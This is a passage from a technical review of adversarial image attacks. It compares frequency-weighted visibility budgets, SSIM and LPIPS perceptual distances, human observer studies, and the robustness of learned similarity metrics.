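In the table that Deng and Karam use, the squared threshold is 118 times as large for the finest pattern as for the most visible one, the (1,3) pattern, and 30 times as large for the constant pattern. So a budget weighted by these thresholds favours both very fine and very smooth perturbations over those in between. The figure of 30 depends on a borrowed threshold, however, and falls to about 3 if thresholds stay flat at low frequencies, as Ahumada and colleagues assumed. Whether a weighted budget encourages smooth blotches therefore depends on the part of the sensitivity curve that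 researchers know least about.

### Weights that do not come from the eye

Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026), in *Frame the adversary*, derive the best step for a budget of the same general form:

$$\delta^{T} M \delta \le \varepsilon^2, \qquad \text{step} \propto M^{-1} \nabla_{\delta} L$$

The matrix M determines how much of the budget a change to the image in each direction uses. For the visibility budget, M converts the pixels to DCT coefficients and divides each squared coefficient by its squared threshold. Applying the inverse of M to the gradient then multiplies each of its DCT coefficients by the squared threshold, which gives the same step as before.

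An attack with many steps can overshoot the budget. Kouni and colleagues then move the perturbation to the nearest point inside the budget. Applied to the visibility budget, their formula turns each coefficient D_k into

$$\frac{D_k}{1 + 2\lambda / t_k^2}$$

with λ just large enough to satisfy the limit. The coefficients that people see most easily shrink the most.

Kouni and colleagues take their weights from a Gabor frame, a large set of overlapping wave patches at different positions and frequencies, rather than from visibility thresholds. They reduce the influence of patches that duplicate others. On average, their ImageNet attacks made on one undefended classifier fooled a different one 74.5% of the time, compared with 33.6% for AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that they ran under an L-infinity cap.

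To compare the two fairly, Kouni and colleagues gave both budgets the same volume, which does not guarantee equal norm or equal visibility. In the two-band example, the weighted budget is an ellipse with half-widths of 1 and 10. A circle of the same area has a radius of 3.2, so the ellipse allows a high-band change about three times as large. The researchers checked visual quality with SSIM on example images but did not test human observers, so some of the gain may come from perturbations that people would notice more.

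### A cap for each DCT coefficient

Deng and Karam put visibility thresholds into a working attack in 2020. They limit each coefficient separately:

$$|D_k| \le \lambda\, t_k$$

A weighted budget becomes a cap on each coefficient as the pooling exponent grows without bound, because only the coefficient that is largest relative to its threshold then counts. The best single step pushes every coefficient to its cap, however weak the gradient. In the two-band example, that step is (1, 10), which again puts 99% of the energy in the high band.

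Deng and Karam adapted an existing method for universal perturbations, which goes through many training images and adds whatever small change is needed to fool the classifier on each. The original method clips the running total to 10 grey levels per pixel value. Deng and Karam instead clip each of its DCT coefficients to twice that coefficient's threshold (λ = 2). To confine a perturbation to the low, middle or high frequency region, they set the caps for all other coefficients to zero. They trained each perturbation on 10,000 ImageNet images and tested it on 50,000 others. The fooling rate is the share of test images whose predicted label changes.

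The middle region did best of the single regions by a wide margin. Perturbations there fooled ResNet-50 on 84.9% of images, 0.7 points more than the pixel-capped baseline. Adding the high region raised the rate to 91.7%. The table gives fooling rates in per cent for all six classifiers. Its second column gives the largest RMS change each budget allows, calculated from the caps.

| Budget | Largest RMS change (grey levels) | VGG16 | VGG19 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet | Inception v3 |
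|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel cap of 10 | 10 | 84.8 | 86.6 | 84.2 | 77.0 | 69.4 | 55.1 |
| Middle region | 13.7 | 86.4 | 86.0 | 84.9 | 83.1 | 72.8 | 60.9 |
| Middle and high | 22.5 | 90.1 | 90.3 | 91.7 | 90.2 | 82.3 | 71.3 |
| All regions | 23.5 | 93.5 | 94.5 | 93.6 | 92.7 | 85.8 | 82.7 |

The gap of 0.7 points is too small to mean much. On VGG19 the middle region did slightly worse than the baseline, while on ResNet-152 it did 6 points better.

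The larger gains could simply come from larger perturbations. The caps for the middle and high regions together allow more than twice the RMS change of the pixel cap, because the thresholds for fine patterns are so high. That is a legitimate advantage if the perturbation is harder to see. Deng and Karam describe the middle-and-high perturbation as nearly imperceptible and the baseline as perceivable, but they judged this from example images.

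Their own thresholds give some reason for doubt. Capping each coefficient separately does not account for how visibility adds up across patterns. If every middle- and high-frequency coefficient were at its cap, the perturbation would be about 16 times threshold on a grey screen by Watson's rule. Photographs hide noise better than a grey screen does, by a factor of four to nine in the comparison with Sen and colleagues' observers, which leaves the perturbation at roughly 2 to 4 times threshold. This is an upper limit because many coefficients stay below their caps.

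In the full-frequency perturbation, many coefficients for the constant pattern and the (0,3) pattern reached the cap, so the attack would have used more of these low frequencies if the visibility limit had been looser. At higher frequencies, the coefficients were closer to zero and the caps hardly mattered, because the classifier responded less strongly to those frequencies.

Deng and Karam also saw colour artefacts on the ground in the photograph when they used only the low region. Caps based on visibility should have made the regions about equally hard to see, so the low-frequency caps were probably too high. The model used to set them describes brightness, but the attack can change red, green and blue separately, and people are most sensitive to colour in broad patterns. The cap on the constant pattern also lets each 8 by 8 block shift by 4.3 grey levels, so two neighbouring blocks shifting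 in opposite directions would create an edge of almost 9 grey levels.

Less visible perturbations did not transfer worse. A middle-and-high-frequency perturbation made on ResNet-152 fooled five classifiers (including ResNet-152 itself) at an average rate of 75.0%, compared with 74.0% for the full-frequency version and 57.2% for the baseline.

### Charging only for coarse structure

Some attacks replace the whole sensitivity curve with a single dividing line. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity*, charge for changes below the line and let the rest through for free. They call their attack SSAH. It uses a wavelet transform, which splits an image into one coarse version and three sets of fine detail. Rebuilding the image from the coarse version alone gives a slightly blurred copy, φ(x), and the attack penalises the difference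 between the two blurred copies:

$$\mathcal{D}_{lf} = \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_1$$

With the Haar wavelet that Luo and colleagues use, the blurred copy replaces each block of 2 by 2 pixels with its average, so the penalty measures only changes to those averages. Adding and subtracting 16 grey levels in a checkerboard incurs no penalty, although the RMS change is 16. The penalty is also about the same for all coarse changes of equal strength, so a wave at 5 cycles per degree, near the peak of human sensitivity, is penalized about as much as a much broader one.

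For a viewer at 33 pixels per degree, the dividing line is at about 8 cycles per degree, which is reasonable because most of the highly visible frequencies lie below it. But the line moves with the size of the image on the screen. For a CIFAR-10 photograph 4 degrees wide, the line is at 2 cycles per degree, and the free band runs from 2 to 4 cycles per degree, a range people see well.

Nothing else in the method's basic form limits the free band. The perturbation stays small because of the other half of the attack, which pushes the classifier's internal representation of the image away from that of the original and towards that of a very different image. This part of the loss drops to zero once the representation is more similar to the second than to the first by a large enough margin, and the attacker then has no reason to change the image further.

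SSAH fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on 98.0% of ImageNet images. Luo and colleagues measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features that a neural network extracts from two sets of images. Lower values mean more similar sets. SSAH scored 3.90, compared with 45.51 for ordinary PGD noise capped at 8/255.

The comparison with PGD is weak evidence about frequency because the perturbations differ so much in size. The largest change SSAH made to any value averaged 0.01 on the 0 to 1 scale, a rounded figure that could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.8 grey levels. Observers in the study by Sen and colleagues began to notice ordinary noise at an RMS change of 2 to 4 grey levels, so SSAH's perturbation might be hard to see whatever its frequencies.

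Luo and colleagues also ran their attack without the low-frequency penalty, which better isolates the penalty's effect. Adding the penalty cut the change in the coarse image by 94%, as intended, and lowered the L2 norm by 23% and FID by 16%. The success rate fell by only half a percentage point. Most of the improvement over other attacks therefore came from how SSAH attacks the classifier's representation.

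Another comparison is closer to a test at matched norm. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest successful L2 change, had a slightly lower L2 norm than SSAH on ImageNet (1.51 against 1.81). But it changed the coarse image 11 times as much, and its FID was three times as high. This suggests that fine changes look better than coarse ones at similar L2 norm, at least to the network that computes FID. (The L2 figures cannot be on the 0 to 1 pixel scale. The paper lists a norm of 1.91 for an attack on CIFAR-10 with a cap of 8/255, which allows at most 1.74. Only comparisons between attacks are safe.)

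Luo and colleagues showed example images but did not test observers. Their attack outperformed its rivals on three commercial image-recognition services. It fooled Tencent's service with 38% of 200 images, compared with 22% for Carlini-Wagner.

### Removing detail instead of adding it

AdvDrop (Duan et al., 2021) is an attack that changes images only by discarding information. It uses quantisation, the rounding step in JPEG compression. The attacker divides a DCT coefficient by a step size q, rounds the result to a whole number and multiplies by q again. With a step of 10, a coefficient of 37 becomes 40 and one of 4 becomes 0. The attacker searches for step sizes that make the classifier fail.

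Rounding with step size q changes a coefficient by at most q/2, so a budget on step size also limits the error in each coefficient. If each step size were twice the threshold for its frequency, every error would stay within its threshold. A single limit on step size for all frequencies would not account for the sensitivity curve.

Rounding accounts for texture without an explicit model of masking. In a plain area, the coefficients for fine patterns are already close to zero, so rounding removes almost nothing. In gravel or foliage they are large and can change by the full q/2, but the texture helps hide the change. The exception is the constant pattern, whose coefficient is large almost everywhere. A step of 40 can shift a whole block by 2.5 grey levels, and neighbouring blocks can round in opposite directions, so a clear sky could show faint square tiles.

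Luo and colleagues measured AdvDrop alongside their own attack. AdvDrop fooled ResNet-50 on 99.8% of ImageNet images with an FID of 11.28, a quarter of PGD's, although its largest single change was about twice PGD's (0.06 against 0.03). It would therefore rank as more visible than PGD by L-infinity norm but much less visible by FID. These measurements come from the developers of a competing attack, and again no observers took part.

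AdvDrop was weaker than SSAH against one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, which was 70% accurate under AdvDrop and 60% accurate under SSAH. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via Invertible Neural Networks* (2022) combines the two approaches by removing features of the original class and adding features of a target image.

### An index without frequency

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*, propose a measure called the normalised disturbance visibility index. Despite the paper's title, the index has no frequency term:

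$$\text{NDV} = 1000 \times \frac{\|x - x'\|_2}{\|x - x'\|_0 + \epsilon}$$

The denominator counts the changed values, and ε here is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The index measures the L2 norm per changed value. It was developed from a comparison in which a patch attack and a diffuse attack had the same L2 norm, but the patch was easier to see. Dividing by the number of changed values gives the patch a higher score, as intended.

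Like any pixel norm, the index ignores where the changes are, so it doesn't distinguish a smooth blotch from fine noise. When an attack changes every value in the image, the index is the L2 norm multiplied by a constant. In the ImageNet comparison by Zhang and colleagues, this was true to within rounding for five of the six attacks, so the index ranks those five in the same order as the norm it was meant to improve on. The exception was the Square Attack, which modifies square patches.

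The index also handles area badly. It halves when four times as many values change by the same amount, whereas a larger pattern is easier to see. In Sen and colleagues' cat photograph, the small block at 35 grey levels and the large square at 12 were both just noticeable, so a good measure would give them about the same score. However, the L2 norm is 3.5 times as high for the square, and the index is 30 times as high for the block.

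Image size causes a similar problem. Against DenseNet-121, Zhang and colleagues' attack scored 0.744 on CIFAR-10 and 0.084 on ImageNet, although the RMS change was about 10 grey levels on CIFAR-10 and 8 on ImageNet. Dividing by the square root of the number of changed values would avoid this, and a patch would still rank as more visible than a diffuse change of equal L2 norm. Their evidence that the index follows human perception is a few example images.

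The attack itself does use frequency. It splits an image into wavelet bands and changes random points in selected bands, keeping the changes that reduce the classifier's confidence in the correct label. On a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, changing only the lowest band succeeded on 95.5% of images. Adding two finer bands raised the success rate to 99.5%, but also raised the perturbation's L2 norm from 1.79 to 2.35.

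### Would a classifier that relies on low frequencies be safer?

Weighted budgets also suggest a defence. Under such a budget, a classifier is vulnerable in frequency bands where it responds strongly and people see poorly, so ignoring the frequencies people can't see could make it safer. Sharma and colleagues propose a defence of this kind, which relies on low frequencies instead of adversarial training. It would also save time, because adversarial training requires attacking the model throughout training.

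In the two-band example, a classifier that ignored the high band would have a gradient of (3, 0), and the attacker's best gain at the threshold of visibility would fall from 10.4 to 3. But a classifier with less information may respond more strongly to what remains. If its low-band gradient rose from 3 to 10.4, the attacker's best gain would be the same as without the defence.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested whether a bias towards particular frequencies makes classifiers more robust. They started from networks trained to imitate activity in the human visual cortex, which resist attacks better than ordinary networks. They measured which frequencies each network relied on by attacking it and taking the spectrum of the successful perturbations. Across the networks, robustness had a rank correlation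 of 0.87 with reliance on frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image and 0.98 with reliance on the band from 28 to 56 cycles per image. Subramanian and colleagues found that people use this higher band to recognise objects.

These correlations do not show that the frequencies cause the robustness, so Shao and colleagues imposed the biases directly. They trained ResNet-18 networks on 50 ImageNet classes, scrambling the phase of every frequency outside a chosen band in 30% or 50% of the training images. This keeps the strength of each frequency but destroys the shapes it forms, so only the chosen band still helps the network identify the object. They trained five networks for each condition and attacked them with PGD at L-infinity budgets from 1/255 to 7/255.

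Networks biased towards low frequencies were as robust as ordinary ones or slightly more so. The gains were small even though this bias changed which frequencies the networks relied on far more than imitating the brain had. Blurring or filtering the training images, a more common method, gave no advantage. A bias towards the human band made networks clearly less robust, and a stronger bias reduced their robustness further. Networks biased towards both the human band and low frequencies were also less robust than ordinary ones.

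In a summary for a conference poster, *Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases Emerge*, the same group (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) made the stronger claim that the biases failed to improve robustness in every condition. The preprint's account of modest gains from low frequencies is more detailed and probably the better guide. Low frequencies do seem to matter somewhat, since scrambling only those below 3.5 cycles per image reduced robustness more than scrambling only the human band did.

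This is evidence that a shift towards low frequencies is not enough to make a classifier robust, but it only partly tests what Sharma and colleagues suggested. The networks still saw many unaltered photographs in training and could use fine detail, which a classifier relying strictly on low frequencies could not. Li and colleagues had earlier reported that a fixed blurring layer at the front of a network improved robustness. Shao and colleagues caution that such a layer also alters the gradients that attacks follow, so it may weaken attacks without making the network's decisions more stable.

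The tests also used an L-infinity budget, which sets the same limit for visible and invisible changes. This matters most for the human band, because on a 224-pixel image at 33 pixels per degree, 28 to 56 cycles per image is about 4 to 8 cycles per degree, close to the peak of human sensitivity. Attacks on a classifier that relied on this band would tend to use the frequencies where people notice changes most easily. The classifier could be less robust at a fixed norm, as Shao and colleagues found, and still be more robust against perturbations that people can't see. The opposite could happen with the low-frequency networks. The band below 3.5 cycles per image ends at about 0.5 cycles per degree, where people are less sensitive than at the peak, so an attacker might be able to make broad changes in shading without anyone noticing. Attacking the same networks under a budget weighted by visibility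 would show whether either effect is large enough to change their ranking.

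## Learned perceptual distances as budgets

A frequency-weighted budget needs a visibility threshold for every frequency, and researchers measured most of those thresholds on plain grey screens. Many attackers instead limit an existing measure of how different two images look. The two most common measures are SSIM, a short formula, and LPIPS, which compares the internal activations of a neural network. Neither explicitly weights spatial frequencies, but both are more sensitive to changes at some frequencies than at others.

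### Structural similarity

SSIM, short for structural similarity, compares two images one small window at a time and averages the results. For a window x of the original and the matching window x′ of the altered image, the score is

$$\text{SSIM}(x, x') = \frac{2\mu_x \mu_{x'} + c_1}{\mu_x^2 + \mu_{x'}^2 + c_1} \times \frac{2\sigma_{xx'} + c_2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_{x'}^2 + c_2}$$

Here μ is the average pixel value in a window, σ² is the variance, and σ with both subscripts is the covariance, which is high when the two windows get lighter and darker in the same places. The constants c₁ and c₂, usually 6.5 and 58.5 on the 0 to 255 scale, keep the fractions stable in dark or flat windows. The score is 1 when the two windows are identical.

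The left fraction compares brightness and the right one compares contrast and pattern, and they can penalize perturbations of the same size very differently. In a flat window with a pixel value of 128, raising every value by 8 grey levels gives an SSIM of 0.998. Adding 8 to half of the values and subtracting 8 from the other half gives 0.48, although both perturbations have the same L2 and L-infinity norms. A blotch much broader than the window changes each window almost uniformly, so it barely lowers SSIM.

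Huang and colleagues' low-frequency face protection scored higher on SSIM than a rival with nearly equal RMS change. But SSIM would give the smoother of two perturbations a higher score whether or not people found it less visible, so this result is weaker evidence that low-frequency perturbations are harder to see.

The formula does penalize noise less in textured regions. In a window whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 30, the same noise of 8 grey levels gives an SSIM of 0.97. The reduction is large only when the variance of the texture is well above c₂, so faint textures reduce the penalty only slightly.

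Clipping pixel values can enforce a norm cap but not an exact SSIM score, so *DASH* puts SSIM in the attack's loss. It blends the outputs of ten norm-limited attacks, choosing the blend by minimising the classifier's confidence in the correct label plus a penalty for lost SSIM. Against one adversarially trained CIFAR-100 classifier, its average success rate was 99.8% at an SSIM of 0.944, while the rival attack AdvAD reached 79.1% at an SSIM of 0.832. Because DASH optimised SSIM, its high score isn't independent evidence that people would find the images cleaner.

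### How LPIPS works

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) starts from a network trained to classify images, such as AlexNet. Each layer of the network produces a grid of positions, and each position holds a list of numbers called activations. Each activation measures how strongly one kind of local pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle, is present there.

To compare two images, the software runs both through the network and keeps the activations of several layers. It then divides each position's list by its own length, so that the squares of the numbers in it add up to 1. Finally, it subtracts the two images' lists, squares the differences, averages them over the positions in each layer and adds up the layers:

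$$d(x, x')^2 = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{w_l h_l} \sum_{p} \left\| \hat{g}_l(x)_p - \hat{g}_l(x')_p \right\|_2^2$$

Layer l has a grid of w by h positions p, and ĝ is the normalised list of activations at a position. For example, activations of 3 and 4 normalise to 0.6 and 0.8. If a perturbation swaps them to 4 and 3, the squared difference is 0.08. If it doubles them to 6 and 8, the difference is zero, because normalising removes the overall strength of the activations and keeps only their proportions.

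Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) use this version for attacks in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*. The original LPIPS also multiplies each pattern by a weight fitted to human judgements of similarity, but Zhang, Isola and colleagues, who developed it, found that it works well without these weights. With AlexNet, the distance uses five layers whose activations are never negative, so it can't exceed √10, or about 3.2. Laidlaw and colleagues use bounds from 0.25 to 1.

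### Keeping an attack inside an LPIPS bound

A threat model is the set of changes that an attacker may make. Laidlaw and colleagues would ideally allow every change that people can't see. Since nobody can compute that set, they allow every image within a fixed LPIPS distance of the original, and call this the neural perceptual threat model:

$$f(x') \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad d(x, x') \le \epsilon$$

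An attack is self-bounded if the classifier under attack also computes the distance, and externally bounded if a separate network does.

For small changes, this budget is a weighted L2 budget. Let J be the matrix that describes how the normalised activations respond to each pixel value. A small perturbation δ then has an LPIPS distance of about ‖Jδ‖₂, and the attacker's best step is

$$\delta \propto (J^{T} J)^{-1} \nabla L$$

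Kouni and colleagues' formula has the same form, with JᵀJ in place of their matrix M. The weights therefore depend on the network and the image, whereas a budget built from human data would take them from visibility thresholds. The inverse makes the attacker's step larger in directions where the network responds weakly.

The inverse of JᵀJ is too large to compute. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so JᵀJ has about 23 billion entries. Laidlaw and colleagues' first attack, Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent (PPGD), approximates the step with five rounds of a standard iterative method. After each step, it moves the image back inside the bound if necessary.

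Their other attack, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), maximises

$$L(x', y) - \lambda \max(0,\; d(x, x') - \epsilon)$$

The penalty is zero inside the bound and grows in proportion to any excess. The attack starts with the penalty's weight λ at 0.01 and multiplies it by ten whenever the result ends up outside the bound, for up to five rounds. If the image is still outside after that, the attack moves it back within the bound.

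An attack's strength depends heavily on how it moves the image back inside the LPIPS bound. One method shrinks the perturbation along a straight line towards the original. Another follows the gradient of the distance until the image is just inside the bound, which usually takes two or three steps and weakens the attack less. Against the same classifier, PPGD left 45.2% accuracy with the straight-line method and 28.7% with the gradient method. Some of a classifier's apparent robustness under an LPIPS budget can therefore come from the method used to move the image back.

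### What observers noticed

Laidlaw and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to test whether the distance matches human vision. They used Zhang, Isola and colleagues' same-or-different test, showing a photograph and an attacked copy in random order for one second each, with a short blank screen in between. The photographs came from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

The study covered seven attacks at three bounds each. Two were PPGD and LPA, and the other five were what Laidlaw and colleagues call narrow threat models:

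- L-infinity and L2 attacks
- a JPEG attack, which changes the image in the frequency domain
- StAdv, which shifts pixels slightly out of place
- ReColorAdv, which remaps the colours of the whole image

The paper reports about 14,000 answers on 2,800 image pairs, or five per pair, but not how many people gave them. Workers called 4.1% of identical pairs different, which gives a baseline for guessing.

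In the table, "noticed" is the share of answers that called the pair different. "Success" is the attack's success rate against a classifier trained to resist that same attack.

| Attack | Small bound: noticed | Success | Medium bound: noticed | Success | Large bound: noticed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity (2, 4, 8 grey levels) | 7% | 30.4% | 11% | 44.3% | 39% | 55.7% |
| L2 (600, 1,200, 2,400) | 8% | 40.6% | 12% | 59.0% | 51% | 88.5% |
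| JPEG | 6% | 19.5% | 16% | 25.2% | 51% | 44.0% |
| StAdv | 8% | 28.1% | 17% | 34.7% | 37% | 55.4% |
| ReColorAdv | 14% | 14.8% | 42% | 30.8% | 75% | 71.1% |
| PPGD (LPIPS 0.25, 0.5, 1) | 7% | 47.9% | 9% | 68.6% | 25% | 91.8% |
| LPA (LPIPS 0.25, 0.5, 1) | 14% | 76.5% | 27% | 98.4% | 45% | 100.0% |

At an L-infinity bound of 4 grey levels, workers called only 11% of pairs different, whereas half of Sen and colleagues' observers noticed noise of about that strength on the panda. Those observers could look for as long as they liked and step back to the original. The workers' one-second viewing time and blank screen made the comparison much harder, so the bounds in this table suit a casual viewer better than a careful one.

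For each attack, Laidlaw and colleagues compared the average LPIPS distance with the share of image pairs in which workers noticed a difference. With AlexNet, the correlation was 0.94, higher than for SSIM or the L2 norm. Even with random network weights, LPIPS correlated better than the L2 norm. But these are averages over groups of images, and raising an attack's bound raises both numbers, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that LPIPS would correctly rank the visibility of two perturbations of one photograph.

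PPGD and LPA provide a harder test of LPIPS as a budget, because both attacks had the same LPIPS bounds. At a bound of 0.5, workers noticed the perturbations in 9% of the PPGD images and 27% of the LPA images. PPGD may have left some of its budget unused. Still, attacks with the same LPIPS bound can differ in visibility, and LPA, the stronger attack, was more visible here.

Of the five narrow attacks, L2 was the strongest for its visibility. The JPEG attack, the only one of the seven that works in the frequency domain, was weak for its visibility. At the large bound, workers noticed each attack in 51% of pairs, but L2 succeeded 88.5% of the time and JPEG 44.0%.

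The low figure for the JPEG attack partly reflects how well training against it works, since each attack faced a classifier trained against it. It doesn't mean that frequency-domain attacks are weak in general. At the medium bound, a classifier trained on L-infinity attacks was only 10.8% accurate under the JPEG attack, and one trained on L2 attacks was 56.6% accurate. The JPEG attack also isn't confined to low or high frequencies, so its results don't show which are easier to see.

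### Training against the LPIPS budget

Laidlaw and colleagues also trained classifiers on images attacked within an LPIPS bound. They tested these and other classifiers on the five narrow attacks at the medium bounds, and counted an image as correct only if the classifier got it right under every attack. Accuracy was 0.5% after L-infinity training, 12.3% after L2 training and 32.5% after LPIPS training, although LPIPS training used none of the five attacks.

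LPIPS training lowered accuracy on ordinary images to 72.6%, compared with 75.3% after L2 training and 89.1% without adversarial training. LPA also reduced the LPIPS-trained classifier's accuracy to 2.4% at the medium bound.

The 32.5% shows that an LPIPS budget includes more kinds of change than a norm budget of practical size, but not that the budget's boundary matches the limit of what people can see. A budget that extended past that limit in some directions could give the same benefit, since a classifier trained on a wider range of changes tends to resist more of them.

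### Do these distances charge frequencies as the eye does?

Hammou, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested 34 measures of image difference in *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision*. In the detection test, they gave each measure a uniform grey image and a copy with a faint patch of stripes, varying the frequency and contrast of the stripes. They took human thresholds from *castleCSF* and assumed a screen with about 60 pixels per degree.

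Their alignment score is the correlation between a measure's output and the stripes' contrast, expressed as a multiple of the human threshold. The score is high if the measure gives stripes at, say, twice the threshold about the same distance at every frequency. In the masking tests, both images also contained a stronger grating or noise, and the human thresholds came from published experiments.

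| Measure | Detection on plain grey | Masking by a grating | Masking by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR (brightness only) | 0.428 | 0.446 | 0.469 |
| SSIM | 0.062 | 0.483 | 0.569 |
| Multi-scale SSIM | 0.682 | 0.559 | 0.535 |
| LPIPS, AlexNet | 0.393 | 0.879 | 0.839 |
| LPIPS, VGG | 0.291 | 0.616 | 0.903 |
| HDR-VDP-3 | 0.695 | 0.861 | 0.897 |
| ColorVideoVDP | 0.890 | 0.701 | 0.570 |

PSNR is the RMS change on another scale, so it weights all frequencies equally. LPIPS scored slightly below PSNR on plain grey. Its response peaks at middle frequencies, as human sensitivity does, but not at the same ones. SSIM scored close to zero because it overweights fine detail, as the flat-window example suggests. Multi-scale SSIM largely corrects this by also comparing smaller copies of the images, in which a broad blotch becomes narrow enough for the window to detect.

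LPIPS was among the best measures on masking, even without training on masking data. This may explain why it agreed so well with the Mechanical Turk workers, who were looking at photographs, despite scoring so poorly here. In textured areas, masking largely determines what people notice. LPIPS is least reliable on clear skies and bare walls, where smooth perturbations are easiest to see.

None of the 34 measures reproduced contrast constancy, the finding that patterns well above threshold look about equally strong whatever their frequency. This affects large budgets because a perturbation at 16/255 is often many times above threshold, where a budget that follows the threshold curve exaggerates how much apparent strength depends on frequency. PSNR, which ignores frequency, is closer to human judgement in that range than at threshold.

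### Contrast sensitivity inside neural networks

LPIPS depends on the responses of an old classifier. Newer distances use larger networks, and several groups have measured how those respond to stripes and noise of different frequencies.

*Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human visual system?* (Cai, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested the image encoders of 45 models. It measured the angle between a network's features for a patterned image and for a uniform one, which is close to how many recent perceptual distances work. No network followed the human sensitivity curve. Many were less sensitive at low frequencies, and this drop was much larger in Stable Diffusion's encoder than in people. Cai and colleagues suggest that the networks may have learned to ignore slow changes in brightness because lighting varies from one photograph to the next. As with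 LPIPS, the networks matched people best on masking.

Hernández-Cámara and colleagues studied multimodal language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words. They measured thresholds from the models' answers instead of their features. Each image was 256 pixels wide and contained noise from one narrow frequency band at one of 160 contrasts. They asked whether the image contained a pattern, using 25 different wordings, and the model had to answer yes or no. The threshold was the contrast at which the model answered yes half the time.

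Across eight open models, the correlation with the human sensitivity curve ranged from 0.31 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5VL to 0.86 for the 3-billion-parameter version, so larger size did not guarantee a closer match. The correlation measures only the shape of the curve, and the 3-billion-parameter version also had one of the two largest errors in absolute sensitivity. The models' sensitivity was mostly too low at low frequencies, and some models were more sensitive than people at high frequencies.

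Like any yes/no test, this method is vulnerable to response bias. A model may answer yes more readily to questions about "noise" than to questions about a "motif", and some models' answers did change a lot with the wording.

Hernández-Cámara and colleagues also added noise to photographs, with the same RMS change in each frequency band, and measured how accurately two of the models classified them. Accuracy dropped most in the bands where each model was most sensitive. The noise was random, so this doesn't test real attacks, but it is another case in which perturbations with the same norm have very different effects depending on their frequency.

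### What low sensitivity would do to a budget

If a distance relied on features that respond too weakly to low frequencies, it would underestimate the visibility of smooth changes, and an attacker would exploit the error. Suppose that people have a visibility threshold of 1 in both a low and a high band, and that the classifier's gradient is also 1 in each. Under a budget that matches human sensitivity, the best step at threshold changes each band by 0.71.

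If the network's threshold is instead three times as high in the low band as in the high band, the best step becomes proportional to the squared thresholds, 9 and 1. Scaled to a distance of 1, it changes the low band by 2.85 and the high band by 0.32. The two steps are equal by this distance, but for people this one would be at 2.9 times their threshold. The classifier's loss would rise by 3.2 instead of 1.4, so the attack would look more than twice as strong only because it was easier to see.

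This is an inference. None of these studies limited an attack using a network's features and then measured which frequencies it used and whether people noticed. The language models' answers are also not a distance, and low sensitivity in them needn't mean low sensitivity in AlexNet. The closest direct evidence is the gap between PPGD and LPA, which shows that a stronger optimiser can find more visible changes within the same LPIPS budget, but Laidlaw and colleagues did not break that gap down by frequency.

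### Attacks on the distances themselves

A distance built on a neural network is vulnerable to adversarial perturbations because the network is. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) used 12,227 sets of image patches, each with a reference and two distorted copies, for which all the human judges had agreed on which copy was closer to the reference. They perturbed the closer copy until the distance measure ranked it as farther.

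Using PGD with a cap of about 4 grey levels, Ghildyal and Liu reversed 78% of the rankings that AlexNet LPIPS had got right, with an average RMS change of only 1.3 grey levels. The same attack reversed 54% for SSIM, 24% for the plain L2 norm and 21% for DISTS, another network-based distance. Changing a single pixel reversed 82% for AlexNet LPIPS. Ghildyal and Liu judged by eye that the changes were imperceptible.

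Ghildyal and Liu's attacks make tiny changes that produce a large LPIPS distance. An attacker with an LPIPS budget wants the opposite error, a visible change that produces a small distance. The results therefore show that LPIPS is unstable, but they don't measure how much visible change an LPIPS bound could allow.

Perturbations made to fool one learned distance also fool others. Ghildyal and Liu moved pixels slightly to fool AlexNet LPIPS, added 20 steps of PGD, and tested the resulting images on other measures. The attack reversed 43% of the correct rankings by the VGG version of LPIPS and 33% of those by E-LPIPS, which averages LPIPS over randomly transformed copies of the images. ST-LPIPS is a version of LPIPS redesigned to tolerate small shifts. Its AlexNet version ranked 91% of the unattacked sets correctly, and the attack reversed 13% of those rankings, about the same as for the L2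 norm.

### More robust distances

Other researchers have trained perceptual distances to resist attack. R-LPIPS uses adversarial training on human similarity judgements. LipSim uses a network whose output can't change by more than its input does in L2 norm, which gives a guarantee against small perturbations. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* that both match human judgements less well on clean images.

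Croce and colleagues avoided that loss. They started from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and measured distance by the angle between its outputs for two images. They fine-tuned the network on attacked images, with perturbations capped at 4/255, so that its output for an attacked image stayed close to the original network's output for the clean one.

In the NIGHTS dataset, people chose which of two images was more like a reference. One CLIP model matched their choices 85.1% of the time on clean images and 0.0% under attack at 4/255. Fine-tuning raised these figures to 91.1% and 71.8%. The gains were smaller on the patches that Zhang, Isola and colleagues had used for LPIPS, which are distorted by noise, blur and similar damage. Agreement there rose from 69.1% to 74.1% on clean images and from 0.0% to 20.3% under attack.

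A good score on NIGHTS doesn't show that a distance works as a visibility budget. The dataset covers similarity in things like pose, colour and the number of objects, and two photographs can match on all of these while one has obvious blotches in the sky. Fine-tuning may make this worse, because it trains the network to give the same output for any change of up to 4 grey levels. By the thresholds that Deng and Karam use, a smooth wave of that height at 6 cycles per degree is nearly six times the visibility threshold on plain grey, yet a bound on the fine-tuned distance would barely restrict it. Cai and colleagues also found that OpenCLIP, the family most of these CLIP models belong to, responded very inconsistently across frequencies, and fine-tuning on attacked images doesn't necessarily correct that.

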